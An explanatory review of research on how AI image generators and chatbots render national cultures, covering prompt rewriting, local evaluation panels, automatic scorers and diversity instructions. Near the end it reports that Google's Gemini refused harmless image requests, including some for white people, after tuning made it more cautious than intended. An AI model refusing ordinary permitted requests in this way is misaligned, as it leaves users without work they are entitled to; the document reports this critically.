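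The markedness of the pictures has a similar problem. It rose in all eight comparisons, though not significantly for India with SDXL. But the team measured markedness as each picture's distance from one made with an unrewritten prompt that named no country, and almost any added detail would increase that distance. In FLUX.2, the United States had the largest typical increase of the four countries, although its flattening score hardly changed. The results for individual words are more convincing.

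India is a partial exception because the image models already drew Indian markers from the original prompts. Descriptions of those pictures from FLUX.2 featured "bindi", "dhoti" and "curry". Rewriting added others, such as "marigold", "rangoli" (patterns made on the floor with coloured powder) and "taj". In SDXL, rewriting also reduced the share of Indian descriptions containing "unpaved" from 6.7% to zero. Rewriting may thus have replaced a picture of a poor India with one of a festive India, which some viewers could prefer even though it is no more varied.

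### Beyond four English-speaking cases

The causal test leaves out Finland, Egypt and Mexico, whose rewritten prompts contain some of the clearest clichés. The team later added Switzerland, the only non-English case, and made pictures from three kinds of prompt: one in German, French or Italian, one in English with "in Switzerland" at the end, and GPT Image's rewritten version of the English one. Rewriting the English prompt introduced words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", while changing the language introduced unrelated ones such as "billboard" and "stovetop". So the markers in the Swiss pictures also seem to come at least partly from rewriting.

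All the causal results depend on one rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the team chose partly for its low cost. A larger model might add details more specific to Finnish lawyers than snow, or it might add even more detail. The two open image models may also respond to long prompts differently from those in the commercial systems. Google's setting for Imagen would have allowed a more direct test, in which the same commercial image model drew each prompt with and without rewriting.

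Coverage is thin outside Europe and the Arab world. Cameroon is the only country from Sub-Saharan Africa, Mexico is the only one from Latin America, and South-East and Central Asia are missing. The words for Cameroon suggest that a wider sample would be useful. They include "Africa" or "African" in all three systems, along with "tropical", "palm" and "west". "West" probably comes from "West Africa", although geographers usually place Cameroon in Central Africa. If so, the rewriting described Cameroon by its continent and placed it in the wrong region.

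The three systems have also been retired or scheduled for shutdown. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as the date for removing DALL·E 3 from its API, and Notebookcheck later confirmed the removal. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave 17 August as the earliest shutdown date for Imagen, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of GPT Image 1.5 for 1 December. OpenAI's *Image generation*, which covers the later GPT Image 2, describes the same automatic revision, and developers can still read the revised text. Researchers could therefore repeat at least the text part of the audit on newer systems that return the revised text.

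## How do people judge AI images of their own country?

Researchers who audit images often decide for themselves what counts as a cliché, but people from the country shown may disagree with them and with each other. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, worked with people from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They used Google's Gemini app to make 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts per country, on subjects such as a person, a breakfast or a birthday party. Team members and 16 people from outside the team judged the pictures of their own countries.

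### Stereotypes that some people mind and others don't

The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and considered about half of these demeaning. The Ugandan group found 60% of its pictures demeaning. The pictures showed poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One Ugandan objected to grass-thatched huts, and another feared that such pictures would put tourists off and harm the economy. The Swiss group saw stereotypes in every picture but found none of them demeaning. They thought the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists.

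Kiden and colleagues attribute the contrast to power, because the Swiss participants felt their country had more control over its image. A simpler explanation is that the Swiss stereotypes were flattering and the Ugandan ones were not. The study can't tell which explanation is right, because the Swiss participants weren't shown images of a poor Switzerland. Neither group had data on tourists, so they disagreed only about what they expected to happen.

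The ratings did not always reflect what people thought. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of Irish families, but in discussion they complained that many of the families were shown drinking. The pictures had made them laugh, which may explain the ratings. They disliked the pictures of birthday parties much more, because these had shamrocks, Irish flags and leprechaun hats, which suited St Patrick's Day rather than a birthday.

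Evaluators from five of the eight countries also found the clothes too patterned or out of date. The Kazakh group saw Uzbek, Mongolian and Russian elements in pictures of their country. Mexican evaluators recognised decorations from *Coco*, a Pixar film about the Day of the Dead, in scenes unrelated to the holiday.

### Region, religion and caste in South Asia

Qadri and colleagues ran focus groups with 15 people who knew Pakistan well, 13 who knew India and eight who knew Bangladesh. The participants suggested subjects, which the researchers turned into 120 prompts for four image models. Each participant reviewed 16 or 20 pictures, four for each prompt.

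Some pictures looked Indian even when the prompt named Bangladesh. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the campaign for official recognition of Bengali, contained Hindi writing. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and a Pakistani participant said the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing. An Indian participant saw upper-caste dances and bhangra, which she described as a men's dance, in the pictures of "Indian cultural dancers", but not the women's dance giddha.

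For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) held five focus groups with 25 Indians, with people from different regions in each group. Participants wrote their own prompts, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced four pictures for each. In the pictures of a "Middle class Indian family", all the women appeared to wear saris, while many of the men wore Western clothes. When the group asked for "Indian people in Western attire", most of the women still wore saris.

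Ghosh and colleagues call this exoticism, where a model exaggerates certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. Exoticism is close to cultural flattening. They use "cultural misappropriation" for cases where a model puts details in the wrong place, such as breakfast dishes from different parts of India on one plate. Many viewers would miss such mistakes, including Indians from other regions. Nine of the 25 participants came from southern India and only one from central India, so the groups were better able to notice errors about some regions than others.

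There is less evidence on caste. Much of what the South Asian focus groups reported about it came from one Dalit academic, who saw dirt, hardship and poverty in pictures of "Daily life of a Dalit person", but no celebrations or dances. In an audit, *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) similarly found that image models showed people from oppressed castes as poor and people from privileged castes as better off. The models also showed Muslim Indians in religious headgear even in situations where people often take it off, and repeatedly showed people from Northeast India in red clothes. However, the researchers interpreted these pictures themselves and did not ask panels of Dalits, Muslims or Northeast Indians.

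### What the prompt says and what it leaves unsaid

Focus groups can explain what is wrong with a picture but not how common the fault is. For *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 pictures. The raters came from ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The prompts described greetings, family life, religion, etiquette and important dates. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from entries in the Cultural Atlas, and people who knew each country well removed unsuitable ones.

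Three people from the country concerned rated how well each picture matched its prompt. If they gave less than full marks, they said whether the picture had failed on something stated in the prompt, something the culture would lead them to expect, or both. For example, the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" asks for a couple. It doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but people who know Hindu weddings expect both.

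The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. The study's headline figures, 68% for explicit failures and 49% for implicit ones, are overlapping shares of that 44%, or about 30% and 22% of all ratings. The models therefore often failed to draw what the prompt asked for, but without a comparison set of non-cultural prompts, it is hard to say how much of this is due to culture. The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate, because raters often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Brazilian" as the part of the prompt that the picture got wrong, usually because something typical of the country was missing or because they couldn't relate to the scene.

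OpenAI's GPT-Image matched the prompts best, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1, followed by Google's Imagen 3 with 0.79. The open models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 and 0.63. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments were about things stated in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, most were about missing things that the prompt did not mention, such as a ritual or the right clothes. The models may have learned less about such customs in Japan and Iran, but each country had its own prompts, and those for Japan and Iran may have included fewer of these details.

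Raters in the study by Nayak and colleagues flagged 10% to 16% of the pictures as stereotyped, depending on the model, compared with three quarters in the study by Kiden and colleagues. The studies differed in their subjects, their models and what they showed people. Nayak's team made one picture per prompt from each model, and they acknowledge that this makes stereotypes hard to identify because raters can't see what recurs across pictures.

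### Who speaks for a country?

Each team had its own rule for who could judge a country's images. Among the larger surveys, Rege, Nie and colleagues (*CuRe*, 2025) had the loosest rule, hiring three people of each country's nationality through an online platform.

| Study | People | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | 36 | People who knew the country from life, work or study, wherever they lived |
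| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | People who grew up in India or had not lived abroad for over ten years |
| Kiden and colleagues | 8 groups | Team members and people they recruited from the same culture |
| Nayak and colleagues | At least 25 per country | Nationals born in the country who had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there (residence optional for China) |
| Rege and colleagues | 3 per survey | Nationals of the country |

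Whether a survey includes emigrants affects its results. In the Irish group, people living abroad reacted more strongly to repeated pictures of Guinness than people living in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard from foreigners. A survey of residents alone would miss this reaction. But residents are more likely to know what people wear and eat now. For a picture in a foreign school textbook, emigrants' views seem especially relevant, since they live among the people who will see it.

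People within a country also differ by sex, age and language. In the Nigerian group, two men found a picture of a person in Nigeria acceptable, but the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. In the South Korean group, the youngest evaluator objected to faces with double eyelids, a feature she linked to pressure on Koreans to look a certain way, but the other two, both aged 57, did not object. Groups of three are too small to show whether sex, age or something else explains such a split.

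City dwellers may also judge rural pictures harshly. Most Ugandans live in the countryside, so a village is a reasonable setting for a picture of Uganda, though not of Kampala. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were probably mostly urban and upper-class, partly because the study required English. They did not recruit systematically by caste or class.

A national panel can also overlook a minority. Before judging the pictures, Kiden and colleagues held workshops with 34 other people, most of them experts. One participant from Myanmar said they had tried almost every image generator to get pictures of Rohingya culture, but the faces and objects were always wrong. The Rohingya are a persecuted minority in Myanmar, and a panel of three Myanmar nationals would probably not include a Rohingya person.

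### What agreement between raters can show

Researchers often report how far their raters agree, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Nayak and colleagues report agreement of 0.32 on how well pictures matched their prompts. Across the eight groups studied by Kiden and colleagues, average agreement over seven questions ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan to −0.06 for Nigeria, with South Korea at 0.01.

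Alpha can be low even when people mostly agree. Suppose three people check 39 pictures for demeaning content, and one of them flags four pictures that the others accept. All three agree on 35 of the 39 pictures, but alpha is about −0.03. Flags are so rare here that raters assigning them at random would agree just as often. The Nigerian group's answers on demeaning content seem to follow this pattern, with 3% of pictures flagged and an alpha of 0.00.

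Everyone in the Swiss group called every picture stereotyped and none demeaning, so the expected disagreement was zero and the formula for alpha divided zero by zero. The alpha of 1.00 reported for both questions is therefore only a convention.

Agreement can also be high because the raters resemble each other. The Irish and Pakistani groups, which had the highest averages, each consisted of women of about the same age. Replacing a varied panel with a uniform one could raise alpha without bringing the ratings closer to what people in the country think.

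A majority of evaluators can miss a mistake in an image of their own country. Gemini drew a person in Switzerland wearing Bavarian lederhosen. On a scale from 1 to 5, two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated the picture 5 and 4 for coherence, while the only German speaker, who recognised the mistake, rated it 1. A majority vote would have accepted the picture, and an average would have made it look mediocre. When raters disagree, researchers should read their comments before treating the minority's ratings as noise.

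### How well automatic scores match local judgement

Because panels are slow and expensive, developers mostly rely on automatic scores. Nayak and colleagues compared several of these with their human ratings using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In judging how well a picture matched its prompt, the highest correlations were 0.31 for UnifiedReward, a model trained on human judgements of images, and 0.30 for VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to produce a score and a reason. CLIPScore, the usual measure based on CLIP, had a lower correlation.

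The best automatic scores reached a correlation of 0.31, close to the 0.38 between human raters. But individual ratings are noisy, so an ideal score would correlate with them more strongly than another rater does. If raters share one underlying view and their errors are independent, a score that captured this view perfectly would correlate with a single rater's scores at about √0.38 ≈ 0.62, twice the 0.31 that the best automatic scores reached.

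VIEScore's reasons also matched the raters' own objections poorly. Four language models rated the agreement between them at an average of 2.19 out of 5. Giving GPT-4o the instructions written for the human raters raised this average to 2.37 and the correlation from 0.30 to 0.32.

Rege and colleagues found similarly weak links between image scores and people's judgements across a wider range of countries. They chose 300 dishes, garments, buildings, people and other items associated with 64 countries, and generated pictures of them with FLUX.1-dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Raters judged how closely each picture resembled four real photographs and how likely it was to be found in their country. A standard score comparing the pictures with real photographs correlated at 0.44 to 0.51 with the resemblance ratings, but only at 0.25 to 0.27 with the likelihood ratings. A score meant to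 measure whether a picture is "culturally relevant" to a named country correlated at only 0.05 to 0.13 with the likelihood ratings.

The question about the country is part of the problem. Given only the name "banku", a Ghanaian dumpling, one model drew a bank. A Ghanaian could truthfully answer that such a picture is likely to be found in Ghana, even though it doesn't show banku at all.

Rege and colleagues propose new scores, some of which also measure how a picture changes when the prompt gives more information, such as "a type of dumpling". They report much stronger correlations with human judgement, but on the question about the country, their best correlation for FLUX.1-dev was 0.28, against 0.25 for the standard comparison with photographs. They also warn that an image model and the model that scores it may have been trained on the same web pictures, which can make the results look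 better than they are.

### Training a scorer on one community's preferences

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes how to train a separate scorer for each community, rather than using a general-purpose score that applies the same standard to everyone. The researchers, from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities, worked with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States.

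Each community built a library of 400 photographs showing how it wanted others to see it. Members discussed the themes, such as education or work, wrote a detailed description of each photograph and marked the important details. The researchers then gave 100 of these descriptions to three image models, which each made one picture per description, about 300 in total. A representative of the community rated the pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that processes pictures and text, to predict these ratings.

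To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, and the same representatives rated the resulting pictures. The table shows how well three automatic scores matched these ratings, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the share of picture pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, 0.50 means the score ordered 75% of the pairs correctly, and 0.22 means 61%.

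| Score | Vision impairments, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The community scorers did best in all three cases, though their lead over LLaVAScore, which uses a general model to rate how well picture and text match, was not statistically significant. As filters, they let through 20% to 50% of the pictures the representatives had rated bad and 69% to 90% of those rated good. Without the extra training, the same model let through nearly everything.

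Part of the scorers' success may reflect image quality more than culture. The researchers deliberately chose image models of different quality, and the representatives couldn't consistently separate poor representation from poor image quality. The test pictures came from the same three image models, so a scorer could do fairly well by recognising the weakest one. Testing the scorers on pictures from a new image model would show how much they have learned about the communities.

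Each scorer was also trained on only one person's ratings. The researchers justify this by saying that the representatives had earned the right to speak for their communities through long discussions, but they did not test whether other members would give the same ratings. When the representative for Kenyans with vision impairments rated pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings had an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So some of the disagreement between raters in other studies is probably due to individual raters being inconsistent.

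Nobody in this study built a scorer for a nation, which would be harder. A disability organisation can discuss what its members want and appoint someone to rate pictures, but it is unclear who could do this for India. The pictures people prefer may also differ from accurate ones. Kenyans with vision impairments wanted to see blind students and workers, partly to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless. A Swiss scorer trained in the same way might give high scores to idealised, brochure-style pictures of Switzerland, and a Ugandan one might give low scores to accurate pictures of villages. For a large country such as India, training several scorers would be more informative than training one. They could be trained with Dalit, Muslim and Northeast Indian organisations, for example, and compared to see which pictures they rate differently.

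## Do these outputs change how people see or express a national identity?

One participant in the South Asian focus groups feared that Bangladeshis who grow up abroad would lose their sense of identity. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens. Experiments have found that AI suggestions change how Indians, Americans and Japanese people write, and that AI pictures can change what viewers believe about a foreign region, at least immediately afterwards. But no published experiment seems to have shown people AI images of a nation and then measured how they felt about that nation or their own.

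### Why everyday images might matter

Benedict Anderson, in *Imagined Communities* (1983), described a nation as a community that its members have to imagine, because they will never meet most of the others. Print helped them do this, since people who read the same newspaper in the same language could picture thousands of strangers doing the same. Billig (1995), in *Banal nationalism*, argued that people don't forget their nationality in ordinary times because habits of language and routine symbols, such as a flag that hangs unnoticed on a public building, keep reminding them of it.

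Both accounts are about how nations persist in general, but people in one country can react very differently to the same symbol. *Banal Nationalism, 30 years on* (Billig and Skey, 2025) describes criticism that stresses these differences. Billig accepted in *Banal nationalism and the imagining of politics* (2017) that events had exposed some over-simplifications in his book.

Billig's idea fits default outputs better than it fits pictures of named countries. A sombrero in every picture of a Mexican street is hard to overlook, but few users would notice that the prompt "a kitchen" has produced an American kitchen. That picture is a small reminder of home for an American, but of someone else's home for a Kenyan. Anderson's idea is harder to apply because chatbot users don't all read the same text, though people who ask in the same language may get similar answers.

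Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to language models in *Same question, different history*. Researchers who study images have drawn on other theories. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) used Edward Said's account of how the West portrays the East to study 396 pictures of 12 countries. They found that image models tended to show Western nations through modern and political symbols and Eastern ones through traditional symbols. In *The Paprika-Effect*, Keszeg examined 80 Midjourney pictures of 20 countries to see which ideas about Central and Eastern Europe they repeat.

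### Who invented the radio?

Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, and Russians credit Alexander Popov. Guey and colleagues asked 11 models about 21 such disputed inventions and discoveries, in 12 languages. The table shows how often the answers named a particular person.

| Person | Language of that person's country | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
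| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | 99% (English) | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | 100% (English) | 100% |

After adjusting for answer length and other factors, the team found that asking in the language of a person's country multiplied that person's odds of being mentioned by 1.8. Someone whom the models would otherwise name in half of their answers would then appear in 64%. The models already named the most famous English-speaking figures so often that asking in English could add almost nothing.

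Amayuelas and colleagues found that changing the language altered "neutral" political texts without bringing them closer to the speakers' culture. When the questions are about inventors, however, the answers do change along national lines. Guey and colleagues call this a computational form of banal nationalism, since a Russian who asks who invented radio is given the name of a national hero, with no hint that the answer depends on the language.

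However, the models named one inventor as settled fact in only 4.6% of answers. The rest mentioned a rival or a dispute. The study did not measure how the answers affected readers. Russia celebrates Popov with an annual Radio Day, so many Russians probably already know about him.

### Writing with AI suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. The others wrote unaided.

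| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts (cosine) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Similarity could rise whichever group moved towards the other, so the team compared Indians who had AI with Americans who did not, and then the reverse. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had AI and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. The Indians' vocabulary also became more varied, reaching the American level, while the Americans' did not change.

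This supports a modest shift towards American style. The gap between 0.22 and 0.12 is small, and the team did not report a test of it. The similarity tests also treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although the texts came from 118 people and each appeared in at least 24 pairs. The results are therefore less certain than the significance levels suggest.

On emails written with AI, the classifier did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time. But the model suggested stock phrases such as "finds you well" to everyone. Much of the convergence may therefore have been towards the standard business email rather than anything specifically American.

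Participants resisted the model's suggestions about content more than those about style. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who chose Christmas was nearly the same with AI (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and three Indians wrote about sushi with AI, while none did without it. The descriptions changed more noticeably. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while one with AI wrote about gifts, family gatherings and happiness.

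All the suggestions came from one model with a Western lean, so the experiment can't show whether an Indian-leaning model would have pulled Americans the other way. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues tested both directions in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026). They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, first without AI, then with a direct draft and an indirect, apologetic one, in varying order. They counted apologies, polite requests and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese employees used more of these markers than the Americans.

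The direct draft changed the Japanese participants' score by 3.70 points, and the indirect one by 0.23. The Americans' score changed by 4.90 points with the indirect draft and 0.53 with the direct one. The team concludes that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture.

A simpler explanation is that people kept most of whatever draft they got. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If r is that share, then roughly

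change in style ≈ r × (style of the draft − writer's usual style)

Because r is close to 0.9 throughout, a draft far from the writer's usual style must produce a larger change, even if people are no more open to foreign styles than to familiar ones. The team also chose the drafts with the greatest contrast. When prompted in Japanese, the models wrote more indirectly than in English, so a Japanese employee would usually get a less jarring draft than the direct one in the experiment.

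Not everyone uses such drafts. The analysis includes only people who asked for one both times, which was 97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans. Some of the others said they wanted to sound genuine. Both writing experiments measured texts that people wrote with AI available, and neither established whether the participants would write differently afterwards or feel any less Indian, American or Japanese.

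### Looking at AI images

The closest experiment on viewers is about a region, not a nation. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed people in the United States six pictures of Middle Eastern men. Some participants saw pictures from Stable Diffusion XL in which every man had a beard, while others saw pictures from a retrained version with varying amounts of facial hair. Both groups then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. A parallel experiment asked about women and head coverings.

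People who saw the uniform set gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw the varied set gave lower ones. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference. Labelling AI images may therefore do little to prevent this effect.

The design probably made the effect easy to find. Before estimating, participants had to describe the facial hair or head covering in each picture, which drew their attention to that feature. They answered immediately, so the effect may have faded within the hour. AlDahoul and colleagues also count a higher estimate as more biased without comparing it with the true percentage. The experiment shows that six pictures can change people's estimates, but it doesn't show that the varied pictures made those estimates more accurate or changed how much anyone liked people from the Middle East.

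Research on other subjects gives mixed evidence about what to expect. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 570 people assessed job applicants, and those who had seen AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to the real candidates who followed. The AI faces were much more attractive than the photographs. AI-generated depictions of an idealised Switzerland might likewise make the real country seem disappointing, but this is a guess.

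Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved people's opinions on policy by only about one point, so slight influence does not necessarily build up over time. However, they did not test national identity, and a picture of a village works differently from an argument about policy. Knowing where a model comes from may not make users more wary of it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot, which was equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as American or Chinese.

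### Advertising, tourism, heritage and schools

Most people who see AI images did not ask for them. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) report that these images increasingly appear in news, advertising and educational material. A cliché that one user could have rejected may then reach thousands of people who never saw the prompt.

Adverts can use national clichés deliberately. Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025), in *The Face of Persuasion*, built a system that adapts an advert to a country by adding symbols from existing adverts aimed there. The Chinese version of one advert had dragons and a red and yellow colour scheme, and the French version had the Eiffel Tower. The system's pictures scored 0.81 on an automatic measure of how well they matched the country, compared with 0.31 to 0.66 for four ordinary image models. Pictures with national markers can score higher on such measures, as Alsudais found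 with traditional clothing, so a high score doesn't mean the advert would appeal to people in China.

Aghazadeh and Kovashka warn against overdoing the symbols. They studied persuasiveness only by asking AI models to compare adverts showing people of different races and genders. The system is a laboratory prototype, not a campaign the public has seen.

Finland's tourism agency, Visit Finland, has used generative AI in a campaign meant to show an authentic Finland. Zhu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Tourism destination stereotypes and generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) generated images*, analysed AI-generated pictures of ten destinations and found them highly uniform. This finding is a reason for agencies to check their pictures, but it doesn't show that the Finnish campaign was clichéd or changed what visitors thought of Finland.

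People may use invented pictures as references for cultural heritage. In *Homogenised Heritage*, an issue of the design journal *Disegno* about Central Europe, Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács describe a test of four image generators on Hungarian painting, folk art and architecture. They scored technical quality separately from cultural fit and style, because a sharp, convincing picture may show a generic "European old town" or a mixture of periods. They argue that the polish makes such a picture a more persuasive substitute for the real thing. Viewers who don't know Hungarian embroidery, for example, are unlikely to notice mistakes in a picture of it.

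In *Generative AI May Prefer to Present National-level Characteristics of Cities*, Ye (2023) asked the Chinese image generator Wenxin Yige for street views of different countries. The images followed stereotypes about whole continents, such as how modern they are. Ye warned that using such images in geography lessons could strengthen these stereotypes, but did not measure their effect on pupils.

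Some people use the clichés deliberately to express a political identity. DIZH's *AI, clichés and right-wing visual narratives* describes work by Roland Meyer, a professor in Zurich, on right-wing groups that use AI tools for propaganda, including pictures of an idealised past. A model that depicted the country in more varied ways would not necessarily change those pictures, because the groups know what they want to see.

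### Will synthetic images reinforce the pattern?

Many researchers worry about a loop in which AI output ends up on the web, developers collect it as training data, and the next models become more biased. Agarwal and colleagues raise this concern about AI-assisted writing but do not measure the effect.

How strong the loop would be depends largely on how much real material remains in the data. Take the invented Mexican streets from the discussion of guidance, where 20% of the training pictures were full of national markers but the model produced them 80% of the time. Suppose that a share f of the next model's training pictures comes from the previous model:

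new training share = (1 − f) × 20% + f × (previous model's output share)

If each model multiplies the odds of a street full of markers by 16, as in that example, the output changes as follows:

| Synthetic share of training pictures (f) | First model | Second model | Third model | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 96% | 96% |

The loop makes things worse in both cases, but the effect soon levels off because real pictures keep entering the data. If synthetic pictures replaced the real ones entirely, ordinary streets would almost disappear. The CLIP filter could raise f, because a picture published with the prompt that generated it will often match that prompt well.

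The example also assumes that every model exaggerates the same thing, but real models don't always do that. AlDahoul and colleagues compared 10,000 pictures of "a person" from Stable Diffusion XL with faces from a subset of LAION-5B, the collection they give as its training data. A classifier labelled 63% of the training faces as white, but 47% of the generated ones. Men made up about half of the training faces and 65% of the generated ones. Adding these pictures to a new dataset could therefore reduce one imbalance and increase another. A loss of variety seems the more likely danger, because Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's pictures were much less varied than its training data.

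Researchers have also looked for signs that text on the web is becoming more uniform, but their usual method can mislead them. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that similarity scores can change just because people write longer or shorter texts. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, where users answer each other's questions, one such score jumped after the launch of ChatGPT. The jump was just as large when Liu and Shu replaced each answer with a random one of similar length. After correcting for length, they found no sign that ChatGPT had made writing more uniform on those sites or in two political forums on Reddit.

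The correction doesn't undermine the experiment with Indian and American writers. Its texts were of similar length, and Liu and Shu rated no study with that kind of design and embedding as at risk. The results from Reddit and Stack Exchange don't contradict the experiment either, because Liu and Shu did not separate writers by nationality. Indians on those sites could have started to write more like Americans without making either site as a whole noticeably more uniform.

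## Do diversified prompts and cultural instructions reduce the bias?

Developers can try to correct a model's defaults by changing the text it receives instead of retraining it. The rewriting step that adds snow to Finnish prompts can also add variety, and OpenAI began using it for this in 2022. But the instructions companies have described mostly concern people's race and gender, which are only part of what makes a picture look American.

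### Diversity instructions in OpenAI's image systems

In July 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The post did not explain the technique, but a New Scientist article in the AI Incident Database reports that a spokesperson said the system modified users' prompts.

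The share of users who saw diverse people could have risen twelvefold only if it was at most one in twelve before the change, so the old pictures must have been very uniform. The new pictures are much harder to judge, because the share could have risen from 8% to 96% or from 2% to 24%.

In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, and OpenAI also noticed a more general "Western point-of-view". OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts so that they asked for more diverse people. Its tests checked whether the rewriting added race and gender to the right prompts, and in what proportions, but none of the tests it lists covered the Western point of view. Early versions also added too much, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none.

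OpenAI scored several versions of the prompt rewriting against its own idea of good behaviour, and the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs with speed and user experience, so users got about a fifth of the improvement achieved in testing.

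*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben obtained in December 2023. They required the system to give people different ancestries with "EQUAL probability", a rule that was gone a month later. Hardly any country's population is split equally among a few ancestries. OpenAI had acknowledged in the DALL·E 3 system card that its choices might not fit "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

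Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions a diversity instruction or a test for cultural bias. Their safety tests cover harmful content such as sexual, violent and extremist pictures. OpenAI may still use such an instruction, and researchers could look for signs of one in the rewritten prompts that developers can read. Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that can search the web before drawing. Searching could help a model that doesn't know what Onam looks like, but it could also lead the model to the most popular clichés about Kerala.

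### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery*, 2024). Google had launched the image-generation feature about three weeks earlier, and then stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a request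 for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get an accurate response.

He did not say whether the tuning changed the image model, the rewriting of prompts or both, but the same mistake is possible either way. The right mix of people depends on the prompt, so a system needs something like P(person | prompt). A rule that uses the same mix for every prompt replaces this with a fixed P(person), which works tolerably for football players but fails for German soldiers in 1943.

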